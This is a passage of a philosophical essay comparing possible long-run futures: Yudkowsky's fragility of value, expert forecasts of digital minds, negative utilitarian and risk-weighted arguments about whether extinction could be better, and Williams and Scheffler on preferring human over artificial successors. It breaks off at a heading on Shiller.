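A hedonist ranks uniform bliss first of the five, while anyone who averages the features ranks it last. The paperclip makers come first if only satisfied desires matter, and fourth if friendship, art and knowledge do. Someone who cares only about agency can't choose between the Vulcans, the aliens and Bostrom's machines, but a hedonist sees no value in the Vulcans or the machines.

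The last two columns show that the ranking depends on how we combine the features as well as on which ones we count. The Vulcans do well if we average the scores, but if we multiply them, the Vulcans get zero because they feel no pleasure. They then fall below the paperclip makers, which seems absurd. A more plausible rule makes consciousness the only requirement and averages the other four scores for anyone who meets it. The aliens then come first with about 0.73, followed by the Vulcans with 0.63, the paperclip makers with 0.43, uniform bliss with 0.25 and Bostrom's society with zero. A hedonist will reject that order, and someone who thinks unfelt desires matter will say it treats the machines unfairly. The tidal-pool culture does well on most of these views because it has some of every feature, though on desires alone it beats only uniform bliss.

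### Fragile value and strange minds

Such aliens seem unlikely if Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, is right. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail, including the standards by which people revise their morals.

He supported this by describing minds that have nearly all of our values but lack one. A mind with no sense of boredom might find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that wanted the feelings of love and discovery, but didn't care whether they were accurate, might forever feel that it had found the perfect partner without meeting anyone. A third mind, with every human value except concern for experience, would make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this last mind was possible.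 He thought that there was more than one value whose absence alone could destroy nearly all the value of the future, though he accepted that this wasn't true of every value.

Whether he is right depends partly on how the goods combine. Suppose a civilization divides its resources among five goods, and each good yields value equal to the square root of its share. If the values add up, an even split yields 5 × √0.2, or about 2.24. An AI that cares about only four of the goods gives each a quarter of the resources, which yields 4 × √0.25 = 2, or about 11% less. If the values multiply instead, the AI's future has no value, because the missing good contributes a factor of zero.

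Yudkowsky's examples support the view that the goods in a future combine by something like multiplication, so that losing one reduces the value of the others. In the galaxy that replays one experience, he thinks the lack of variety spoils the pleasure that remains. A hedonist would see an enormous amount of joy in the same galaxy, with one minor flaw. The essay doesn't settle this disagreement, and Yudkowsky wrote that a full defence would draw on about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly worry that a single unnoticed moral error could leave a common-sense utopia far short of the best possible future.

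The loss also depends on how completely one set of goals controls the future. An AI that uses every star for its goal has no reason to leave any matter for good things it doesn't value. In a galaxy of many competing minds, those things might survive because some minds want them, or because nobody bothers to remove them.

Yudkowsky thinks a very intelligent mind would judge its goals by the goals it already has, so its intelligence would not lead it to notice that they were deficient and repair them. He also does not expect it to acquire boredom merely because boredom is useful. A diner with a thousand dinners left who wants the greatest total enjoyment might try fifty restaurants, then eat at the best one for the remaining 950 nights. She explores only enough to find a good option, whereas humans tire of a favourite restaurant even when they know it is the best. Evolution gave us a taste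 for novelty as an end in itself, and Yudkowsky thinks most possible minds would lack it.

In a passage of the same essay that sounds like the opposite view, Yudkowsky says he'd welcome a galactic civilization of beings who look nothing like him and pursue pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. He thinks the future looks like that if things go well. *In Praise of Boredom*, published eleven days earlier, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities he would put at the top of a short list. He writes that the future would lose most of its expected value without any one of them, but that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just those few.

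The two claims are consistent because cosmopolitanism, in this sense, is about which minds matter once they exist, including minds very unlike ours, while fragility is about what has to go right for such minds to exist and flourish. Similarly, you can believe that there may be wonderful poems in thousands of languages you can't read, and also that a monkey at a typewriter will almost certainly produce gibberish in all of them.

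The wording is still slightly inconsistent. Aliens inherit nothing from human morality, so if a good future strictly required that inheritance, no alien civilization could be worth much. The earlier essay's friendly aliens make sense only if inheritance is the one reliable route we have to a good future, and another species might reach the same goods by luck or by a similar evolutionary history.

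### Whether the list is merely human

One objection is that humans who rank futures by sympathy, novelty, friendship, art and knowledge favour their own kind while claiming to be impartial. These goods look suspiciously like the interests of the people who write about the far future. A paperclip maker could also call its ideal "cosmopolitan" because it welcomes paperclips of every size, colour and alloy, and if its tolerance is a sham, ours might be too.

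Yudkowsky replies that any standard we use has to be represented in our brains, including the one by which we call others parochial. A standard represented in our brains can still be about something other than us. A judge who learned fairness from her parents and teachers can apply it to a foreigner whose customs she dislikes. Likewise, humans can care about the suffering of aliens who would never care about ours. Giving equal weight to every possible goal wouldn't be more impartial in any useful sense, because we would have to help a sadist as much as his victims.

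This reply shows that an impartial standard can have a human origin, but not that any particular list is impartial. The paperclip example is poor evidence that one is, because Yudkowsky chose paperclips to discourage readers from sympathising with the machine. If the machine instead filled the galaxy with elaborate music and was conscious of every note, far fewer people would call the result worthless. So we can't tell from the paperclip example whether we object to alien goals in general or only to dull ones.

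We can test a proposed good by asking whether it can be described without mentioning anything peculiar to humans. Caring about another mind for its own sake passes, but laughter and romantic love probably fail, since they depend on our bodies and our evolutionary history. The test won't satisfy someone who thinks even the abstract goods are human tastes, and an AI that only wanted to make paperclips wouldn't value any of them. But it separates people who want to be impartial from those who openly prefer a human future because it is human, a position that needs its own defence.

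### What experts expect of digital minds

The cases so far show what might matter if non-human minds existed. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about how likely such minds are in computers. Of these, 18 were researchers on digital minds and 18 worked on AI research or policy. Another 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, seven were professional forecasters, and four claimed no specific expertise. Participants gave probabilities and explained them in writing.

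The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. It counted only systems made by Earth's civilization whose capacity for welfare (to be benefited or harmed) was at least roughly that of a typical human. For some questions, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.

| Question | Median answer |
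|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% |
| Will anyone ever create one? | 73% |
| Will one exist by 2030? | 20% |
| Will one exist by 2040? | 40% |
| Will one exist by 2050? | 50% |
| Will one exist by 2100? | 65% |
| Could a computer have welfare without any capacity for experience? | 10% |

Participants gave a median probability of 88% that brain simulations could in principle have experiences, and 70% that machine-learning systems could. They still expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system, because companies are already building such systems. Assuming the first digital mind is created by 2040, the median estimate was that digital minds would have the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of its creation, and of a trillion within ten.

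A large capacity for welfare could lead to great happiness or great misery. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median forecast for the total welfare of digital minds in their first decade was 5 and the mean was 4.4. About a fifth of respondents expected a negative total. Optimists thought designers would build minds that enjoy their work, while pessimists pointed to neglect, mistreatment and painful training. These forecasts cover ten years at most, so they are weak evidence about a galaxy millions of years from now. The value of a galaxy run by unaligned AI needs separate estimates.

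The sample probably leans towards people who take digital minds seriously. Caviola and Saad recruited through digital minds research groups, academic networks and AI policy organisations, and most participants reported some link to communities such as effective altruism or AI safety. Answers varied widely with background. The median probability of a digital mind by 2040 was 50.5% among the specialists and 15% among the professional forecasters, although seven forecasters are too few to show much. Caviola and Saad recommend reading their results alongside a larger survey by Noemi Dreksler, Caviola and others, in which 582 AI researchers gave medians of 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Those figures are similar to theirs, but the larger survey covered only AI systems and didn't require them to have a human-like capacity for welfare.

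The low figure for welfare without experience is directly relevant to Bostrom's society, but it rests on weak answers. Only 50 of the 67 participants responded. Many gave a view without reasons, some said they had never thought about the question, and at least one took a computer's welfare to mean its ability to help humans. Those who thought experience was necessary said very little about desires, agency or knowledge as other possible bases for welfare.

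Even a 10% chance that unconscious machines can have welfare could matter if they greatly outnumber conscious ones. Suppose there are a hundred unconscious machines for every conscious one, and that each would have the same capacity for welfare as a conscious machine if unconscious welfare is possible. The unconscious machines then have ten times the total expected capacity of the conscious ones. But some participants thought that experience contributes far more to welfare than anything else does. If they are right, and an unconscious machine has, say, only a thousandth of a conscious one's capacity, the expected total for the unconscious machines falls to a hundredth of that for the conscious ones.

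## When an empty universe would be better than an inhabited one

A universe with a trillion digital minds could be far better than an empty one, or far worse. A future has negative value when the bad in it outweighs the good, and if we should expect such a future, humanity's survival lowers expected value. Suppose that *v*, the expected value of the future if humanity survives, is −0.1, and that extinction would leave an empty universe with a value of 0. Raising the probability of survival from 60% to 90% then lowers expected value from −0.06 to −0.09. In this case, work to prevent extinction would do harm, even though an optimist considers it the most valuable work in the world.

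An inhabited universe can be worse than an empty one if it contains more suffering than happiness, if suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness, or if new happy lives add no value while new miserable lives subtract it. The table applies each idea to 100 people, with a welfare of 1 for a happy life and −10 for a tormented one.

| Assumption | Happy lives | Tormented lives | Total |
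|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tormented lives, equal weights | 95 | −50 | 45 |
| 15 tormented lives, equal weights | 85 | −150 | −65 |
| 5 tormented lives, suffering counts double | 95 | −100 | −5 |
| 5 tormented lives, new happy lives add nothing | 0 | −50 | −50 |

The second row differs from the first only in its facts, while the last two rows apply different values to the same facts. It isn't obvious what "double" means, because we have no independent scale for comparing pleasure with pain. If a woman would refuse to endure a day of the worst pain in return for thirty days of the greatest pleasure, we can say that the pain is larger than the pleasure, or that it is the same size but matters more. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, thinks neither has a natural unit, so he treats one unit of each as equal and any remaining disagreement as factual.

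### A threshold that no happiness can offset

Karl Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure". Taken literally, this suggests negative utilitarianism, on which an outcome with more suffering is always worse, however much happiness it contains. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a weapon that could kill every human instantly and painlessly. He argued that negative utilitarians must think it better to use the weapon, because everyone who lived on would suffer at least a little. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that Smart overlooked animals, which would go on suffering without us. Negative utilitarianism therefore supports human extinction only as part of the end of all sentient life. Few philosophers now take the view seriously.

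A less extreme view is that happiness can make up for most suffering but not for the worst. On this threshold view, some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes the world worse, however many blissful lives come with it. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives the view from five premises. He doesn't endorse it, but wants to find out what we must give up to avoid it. In the table, a "slightly bad" life is one that is almost worth living.

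| Premise | What it says | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other | Ruth Chang and Derek Parfit, who think some populations are neither better, worse nor exactly as good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C | Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin |
| Separability | People whom a change doesn't affect make no difference to whether it is an improvement | Average utilitarians, who rank populations by average welfare |
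| Torture | Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad lives | Total utilitarians, who add up everyone's welfare |
| Outweighing | Any group of good lives makes the world worse if enough slightly bad lives come with it | Lexical total utilitarians, such as Jacob Nebel |

Mogensen first shows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a thousand slightly bad lives. Separability implies that adding the same lives to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the ranking. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than two thousand slightly bad ones, and ten billion no worse than ten trillion. But this contradicts the torture premise, which says that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of slightly bad ones.

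However many blissful lives we add to the world, the outweighing premise implies that adding enough slightly bad lives with them, perhaps a trillion, would make the world worse overall. A single tortured life is worse than that trillion, so adding it instead would also make the world worse overall, as the threshold view claims.

Giving up completeness would change little, though it seems the least demanding way to avoid the conclusion and Mogensen finds it plausible. We could no longer infer that one tortured life outweighs any amount of happiness, but the remaining premises would still imply that ten billion do. One estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10<sup>28</sup>. A future of that size would contain ten billion tortured lives even if only one person in a billion billion were tortured.

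Mogensen can't take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. Without separability, whether it would be good to have a child might depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Parfit thought it absurd that Egyptology should bear on that decision.

Someone who rejects the torture premise will naturally say that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion long lives of unrelieved agony. The philosopher Tim Mulgan finds this repugnant, while Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson say they cannot see why. One could instead hold that neither population is worse than the other. Mogensen shows that anyone who holds this view and keeps the outweighing premise must still accept that extinction would be no worse than a future with enough tortured lives, however good the other lives were.

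Lexical total utilitarians, who reject the outweighing premise, give each life two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for minor pleasures and pains. In the simplest version, they add up each score across the population, compare the totals for deep goods, and use the other totals only to break a tie. A single deeply good human life then outranks any number of lives that are bad only in minor ways.

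The suffering on Earth may already exceed the happiness if the outweighing premise is true and most ants and farmed chickens have slightly bad lives. American farms raised nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, and the world has some ten thousand trillion ants. A lexical total utilitarian can deny this conclusion, provided the animals' lives are only slightly bad.

Even the threshold view does not by itself imply that extinction is desirable. The threshold could be so low that we have real doubt about whether anyone will ever fall below it. The view also only ranks outcomes as better or worse, and we might have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on that ranking.

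Many readers find the threshold view appealing when they read Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", about a joyful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery. Some citizens leave when they learn the truth. Mogensen thinks we sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child, and he points out that their leaving doesn't help her. He then imagines that she lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her misery, but that rescuing her would end it. In this case, he no longer feels that the city's joy is too little to justify leaving her to suffer. Jamie Mayerfeld, discussing a similar case from William James, says that his own intuition stays the same after such a change.

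### Suffering against oblivion

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, ran into clashes of intuition like this so often that in 2016 he surveyed people about them. He recruited 1,090 respondents through Twitter and Tumblr, told them to choose whatever would make them selfishly happier, and published the answers in Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results*. His questions included these:

- Would you rather work sixteen hours a day, every day, as a McDonald's cashier until you can no longer do the job, or die painlessly now?
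- Would you rather live to 120 and be unhappy most of the time, or have ten happy years and then die?
- Would you prefer a world of 100 trillion trillion miserable beings who don't quite wish they had never been born, or a world of one million beings who consider it a utopia?
- How sure of going to heaven would you have to be to prefer a world with heaven and hell to one where death is the end?

People disagreed widely. On the last question, 320 respondents would reject oblivion only if they were certain of heaven, while 69 preferred even certain damnation to oblivion. Alexander had expected each respondent to favour either oblivion or suffering across all the questions, but he found only weak correlations between answers. Respondents who leaned towards oblivion were slightly more likely to support a right to suicide, slightly less happy, and less interested in having their bodies frozen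 in the hope of revival.

He had also expected this preference to predict whether people thought it good to create new sentient beings, but it didn't. Those views correlated only with answers to the question about the two worlds, which is nearly the same question. So even if nearly everyone would choose a hard life over death, we couldn't infer that they would think a universe of such lives better than an empty one.

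The respondents followed one blogger and his circle and chose to take part, so we can't infer from their answers how common each view is in general. Some respondents complained that their answers depended on what "unhappy" meant. Alexander also tested many correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the weak ones may be due to chance.

### Happy lives that add nothing

Many people think that a child's future happiness doesn't make it good to have the child, but that it is bad to have a child who will know only misery. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. It seems to make survival a loss almost automatically, because any long future will contain some miserable people, and the happy ones won't count in its favour.

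Mogensen argues that this inference fails because it assumes that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. He describes possible worlds in which people have the following levels of lifetime welfare:

| World | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| Modest | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The mixed world seems better than the modest one, since the same people exist in both and Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. The procreation asymmetry implies that the small world is not better than the modest one, which only adds people whose lives are worth living. But if the small world were better than the mixed world, it would also have to be better than the modest one. So the small world isn't better than the mixed world, even though the mixed world adds a bad life and a good life that supposedly counts for nothing.

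The same reasoning causes trouble for people who want to say that survival is good. Suppose Afryea lives alone with a welfare of 5. In a second world, her welfare is 6 and Beom-seok also exists, with a welfare of 1. A third world, where both have 5, would be better than the second. But the third world only adds a worthwhile life to the first, so under the asymmetry it is not better than the first. The second world therefore can't be better than the first either, even though Afryea is better off in it. The asymmetry makes it hard to rank an inhabited future above or below an empty one, unless misery is common enough to settle the matter.

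Mogensen finds a similar gap in David Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar holds that avoiding pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy its absence, while missing out on pleasure is bad only for someone who exists. Any life with some pain would then have disadvantages compared with never existing, and no advantages. But Benatar also accepts that a life of mild pleasure without any pain is no worse than never existing. A life with far more pleasure and one brief pain seems better than that mild life, so it can't be worse than never existing.

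### Whether misery will predominate

Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, and thinks it is good to create happy lives, may still expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness. A cod can produce a million young or more, and almost all of them die early. If most sentient lives are like that, the average life on Earth may already be bad. How much this bears on the distant future depends on whether people spread such lives, replace them with happier ones, or create digital minds that outnumber them.

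In 2018 Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued that reducing the risk of human extinction has positive expected value. They thought our descendants would reason better than we do and would use their technology to pursue aims that we would mostly endorse after enough thought. For one estimate, they assumed that people would spend forty times as much on altruistic aims as on the opposite ones.

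Anthony DiGiovanni replied in 2021 that anyone who had predicted in 1921 that moral progress would soon reduce the suffering humans cause would have failed to foresee factory farming. He also worried that people would take wildlife to other planets or simulate it. Even a one-in-a-million chance that they do so on the scale of a million Earths would add, in expectation, an Earth's worth of wildlife. DiGiovanni thought the ratio of altruistic to anti-altruistic spending was at most ten to one, which would be enough to reverse the estimate.

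Much of DiGiovanni's case assumes that suffering deserves extra weight, but the part based on Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile does not. If he is right, a good future requires many things to go right together, while agony requires only a mind that can feel pain. For example, a civilization that lost its sense of boredom would lose most of what makes its pleasures worth having, but its pains would be just as bad.

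Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, listed six arguments that human expansion into space would be good, six that it would be bad, and eleven that could go either way. Many of these arguments form opposing pairs. Violence and poverty have declined, but people have built factory farms. People mostly mean well, though some want power or revenge. Future minds may gain from working together, but they could threaten to torture copies of one another. Beings that can suffer may be able to protect themselves, or they may be the ones who can't.

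Anthis scored the strength of each argument and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how the total varies with the method and with whose scores are used, so they don't mean there is a 70% probability that the future will be bad. Anthis urges extreme caution about all such estimates.

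The disagreement depends heavily on what each side assumes about minds that can't protect themselves:

| | Animals | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Brauner and Grosse-Holz | Factory farming will probably end or improve, and people may relieve suffering in the wild | Even powerless minds may do well on balance, because those who design them will care more about creating happiness than misery |
| DiGiovanni | Factory farming may end, but people probably won't reduce wild suffering by default and might spread it | People will find these minds even harder to sympathise with than animals |
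| Anthis | Farmed and wild animals suffer more than anyone else today, though technology may end factory farming | Small, strange minds without political power will probably be very numerous |

Anthis objects to the argument that humanity should survive for now and decide later whether its future is worth having. He thinks it assumes that our descendants will choose well, which pessimists doubt. A civilization spread across many stars would also have no easy way to stop. Even so, neither he nor DiGiovanni concludes that anyone should try to cause extinction. Both would instead put more effort into improving the future. DiGiovanni adds that attempts to raise extinction risk would betray people with other values and might cause other catastrophes.

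In the preprint *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) doubts that we can predict even whether the future will be good or bad. Philip Tetlock found that expert political forecasts were little better than chance after about five years, but prominent arguments for preventing extinction assume that lives will be good on average for 100 million years or more. If we are completely ignorant, good and bad futures cancel out in expectation, and Kruus calculates that preventing existential catastrophes does less good per dollar than some global health charities. If we are only somewhat ignorant, the comparison depends on how many future people we expect there to be.

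These forecasting failures don't seem to show that we know nothing about the future. Someone who can't say who will win an election in ten years can still be confident that the voters will try to avoid pain. That is some reason for optimism about minds that can leave a bad situation, but little reason for optimism about digital minds that can't.

### A risk-averse case for extinction

Even people who expect the future to be good on average may fear how bad it could be. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, weights each outcome by its probability alone. Suppose a birdwatcher gets equal pleasure from every new species. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. According to the theory, she should take the gamble because it yields 50 on average, yet choosing the 49 seems reasonable.

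The philosopher Lara Buchak developed an alternative that permits this choice. Her risk-weighted expected utility starts from the value of the worst possible outcome. It then goes up through the better outcomes in order, and for each one adds the improvement over the outcome below, multiplied by a weight. If the outcomes from worst to best have values *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>, …, *u*<sub>n</sub>, and *P*<sub>j</sub> is the probability of getting at least *u*<sub>j</sub>, then

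risk-weighted expected utility = *u*<sub>1</sub> + *R*(*P*<sub>2</sub>)(*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *R*(*P*<sub>n</sub>)(*u*<sub>n</sub> − *u*<sub>n−1</sub>).

The risk function *R* turns probabilities into weights. It rises continuously from *R*(0) = 0 to *R*(1) = 1. If *R*(*P*) = *P*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *R*(*P*) = *P*<sup>2</sup>, an even chance of doing better gets a weight of only a quarter, so bad outcomes matter more.

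If survival brings a 0.7 chance of a future worth +1 and a 0.3 chance of one worth −1, and extinction is worth 0, then the expected value of survival is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If we instead square the probability of the good future, survival scores −1 + 0.7<sup>2</sup> × 2 = −0.02, so extinction is slightly better. Someone who weighs risk this way would prefer survival only with at least a 71% chance of the good future.

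In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies this theory to longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and make it a good one. He measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column shows each future's weight if *R*(*P*) = *P*<sup>1.5</sup>, which represents moderate risk aversion.

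| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10<sup>11</sup> | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can support a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or one that raises it by the same amount, with extinction coming peacefully and painlessly. The probabilities of the other outcomes rise or fall in proportion. By ordinary expected utility, the first charity adds about a billion happy years. But the risk-weighted measure gives the miserable future nearly five times the weight of the happy one, although the happy one is a hundred times more likely, so on this measure the donor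 does best by supporting the charity that makes extinction more likely.

Pettigrew suggests that this might hold even for donors who like risk. He imagines a climber leading eight people roped together. Five would accept the danger of going on and three would not, but she can't consult them. He thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could seriously harm others, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so we should choose cautiously on their behalf. Many readers will take the conclusion to show that something is wrong with the longtermist's values. Pettigrew remains agnostic about whether we should accept it.

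Mogensen disputes that individuals' attitudes to risk justify a cautious choice for everyone. In his example, Afryea and Beom-seok both weight probabilities by squaring them, and their welfare depends on which of a hundred tickets is drawn. The calculations here use 0.005 for a small bonus in his example.

| Ticket | Option A: Afryea, Beom-seok | Option B: Afryea, Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | 2.005, 0.005 | 2, 0 |
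| 90–99 | 5.005, 2.005 | 2, 5 |
| 100 | 0.005, 2.005 | 2, 0 |

Whichever ticket comes up, total welfare is 0.01 higher under option A. Yet both people prefer option B. For Afryea, B scores 2 and A scores 1.995. For Beom-seok, B scores 0.05 and A scores 0.029. If we want to respect their attitudes to risk, we should choose B, but Pettigrew's method ranks A higher because it applies the risk function to total welfare.

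Pettigrew had considered a similar conflict and attributed it to people having different attitudes to risk, but Afryea and Beom-seok have the same attitude. We can't respect future people by working out a risk-weighted score for each of them and adding up the scores, because a person who might never exist has no level of welfare in the outcomes where she doesn't exist, and so has no such score.

Donors who are themselves risk-averse still face Pettigrew's first argument. Counting animals or digital minds doesn't obviously answer it, because that makes the miserable future worse as well as the happy one better. These donors could hold that art and science have value beyond the pleasure they give, which would raise the value of the happy future alone. Pettigrew finds that this reverses his result for the donor in the table if the happy future becomes more than about 2.5 times as valuable. For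 someone only slightly more risk-averse, with an exponent of 1.6, making it eight times as valuable is not enough.

The argument also depends on how probable the happy future is. Suppose it has a probability of 10% and the miserable one 0.1%, so the ratio is still a hundred to one. With the exponent at 1.5, the happy future gets about twenty times the weight of the miserable one, and the same moderately risk-averse donor should try to prevent extinction.

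## Whether people may prefer a human future to an equally good non-human one

Suppose that either a trillion descendants of people now alive or a trillion artificial beings will fill the galaxy, and that in the second case no humans exist. The two populations are equally happy, free, wise and fond of their friends, and their art and science are equally good. Both futures score 0.8 on the value scale, so an impartial judge would have no reason to prefer either, but many people would still want the human one.

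People who prefer a human future to an equally good non-human one may have a good reason, which anyone indifferent between the two would be overlooking. Or the preference may be optional, like a woman's preference for the town she grew up in over an equally pleasant one. It could also be a bias, like that of a judge who goes easy on defendants from his own village.

It is hard to imagine the two futures as equally good. Someone who dislikes the artificial galaxy may be picturing Bostrom's society of unconscious machines, or may doubt that machines could really love their friends. An impartial judge could share those worries, because they are reasons to think the artificial galaxy is worse. Someone prefers humans as such only if they would still favor the human future after setting those worries aside.

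### Williams on the human prejudice

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams argued that people can favour humans without making any mistake. They need claim only that humans are more important to us, though critics often suppose they must think humans matter more to the universe. Williams thought that nothing matters to the universe, because it has no point of view. Renaissance writers could believe in the absolute importance of human beings because they believed that God was watching, but without such a belief, things can be important only to somebody.

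Critics also say that "she's one of us" is no better as a reason than "he's white". Williams replied that racists and sexists rarely relied on race or sex alone when they had to justify themselves. They made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they excluded. By contrast, we treat "it's a human being" as a reason by itself. When we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without knowing anything else about them, and we don't justify this with a theory about human intelligence.

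Peter Singer wants us to consider each individual's characteristics, such as self-awareness and rationality, rather than its species. Williams asked why those characteristics should count when being human doesn't. If they count because we prize them, being human should count too, since we also prize human beings. If they count because the world is better for containing them, the argument again relies on absolute importance. Singer would appeal to suffering, and some utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams thought a person who shared that experience for a few seconds would want to annihilate the planet. But he was considering an observer who takes on only suffering, and one who also felt every pleasure might want to preserve the planet.

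Williams ended with a story about aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they offer to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our customs. Some humans collaborate and others resist in the name of humanity. Williams thought the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea we already use without stating it. Collaborators who accept only principles that any rational being could share might even have to agree to humanity's removal, if the aliens concluded that this part of the universe would never improve while we were in it. Williams wrote that "Which side are you on?" is the only question left at that point.

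The story is less helpful for choosing between the two galaxies. The aliens want to change or remove people who already exist and object, but nobody has to remove anyone to create the artificial galaxy. Part of Williams's contrast with racism also fails for artificial beings. He pointed out that animals can't ask us to justify ourselves, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. Artificial beings as wise as we are could ask us for a justification, and he accepted that the arrival of articulate aliens would raise a new kind of question.

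Loyalty is the remaining reason to prefer a human future, and Williams allowed that people may dispute the merits of any particular loyalty. Julian Savulescu objected that Williams had underestimated how much speciesism resembles racism and had ignored the arbitrariness of species membership. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams's conclusions against these criticisms. Arbitrariness alone seems a weak objection, because nobody chooses their parents either, and we don't think less of people for loving them. But a son who loves his mother doesn't think strangers are mistaken if they care no more about her than about other women. If loyalty to humanity is similar, people may prefer a human future, but they aren't wrong to be indifferent.

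### Projects that need successors

In *The Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2012) examined how ordinary projects depend on later generations. He asked readers to suppose that they would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after they died. He thought few people would be indifferent because they wouldn't be there to see it, and few would add up the joy and suffering it would end before deciding whether to be sorry. He also thought many would lose interest in things they now do. For example, scientists work on cancer treatments that may not succeed in their lifetimes, but they would have much less reason to continue if there would soon be no patients.

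The asteroid also kills everyone's friends and children, which could explain most of the horror. Scheffler therefore turned to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years but everyone can still live to old age. James imagined widespread apathy, in which even food, music and sex lost their appeal. Scheffler assumed only that people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He called this the afterlife conjecture, using "afterlife" to mean the lives of others after our own deaths. If it is true, the birth of strangers matters more to us, in some respects, than our own survival. He acknowledged that he was speculating about how people would react.

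His cases compare a human future with no future at all. We need to know whether artificial successors would suffice in place of humans, and the answer varies by project.

| Project | What it needs later | Would artificial successors do? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a cure for cancer | Patients with human bodies | No, but they would not need the cure |
| Developing a theory in physics | Minds that can understand and extend it | Yes |
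| Writing a novel about a marriage | Readers who care about people like the characters | Perhaps, if they know human life well |
| Keeping up a religious or national tradition | Members who regard it as their own | Only if they grow up in it or join it |

Tradition provides the clearest reason to want human successors. Scheffler describes traditions as practices meant to preserve what people value beyond any one lifetime, and thinks participants see themselves as custodians. A scholar might spend thirty years on a dictionary of Welsh that she expects her pupils' pupils to finish. If an artificial civilization archives her notes and writes equally good dictionaries of its own languages, the outcome is no worse by an impartial standard, but she has still lost what she was working for. That gives her a reason to prefer a future in which people go on speaking Welsh, though a non-human observer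 would not share it.

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher argues that artificial beings could themselves provide a collective afterlife, and that creating them could make our lives more meaningful. The beings he has in mind would have a mixture of human and non-human qualities. For example, a robot that grew up speaking Welsh could finish a Welsh dictionary that people had begun.

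Thaddeus Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, thinks the end of humanity would matter to us because we are attached to humanity, rather than because we want to contribute to its future. If so, Danaher's robots may not be enough, just as a widower still misses his wife after meeting someone who could do everything she did.

In a review of Scheffler's later book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), the philosopher Hilary Greaves doubts that such attachments provide independent reasons. Scheffler says we have reasons to care about future people because we love humanity, because other things we value would disappear with it, because our activities depend on it, and because we and they benefit each other. Greaves replies that the points about love and value mostly describe what we already care about. If someone asks why we should worry about future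 generations, it doesn't help much to say that their destruction would distress us. She also thinks it would be grotesque to protect quadrillions of future people largely because their existence makes our own lives feel worthwhile, though Scheffler denies meaning this.

Greaves suggests that people love humanity and value its future partly because they recognise that future people matter in themselves. If that is the whole explanation, it counts against preferring the human galaxy, because the artificial beings matter in themselves just as much. But people don't usually transfer their love to an equally good alternative, even when the love began as a response to good qualities. It seems reasonable to be attached to the civilization that produced one's language and grandparents. Again, this makes the preference permissible but gives a reason for it only to people who have the attachment.

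### Shiller's case for replacement

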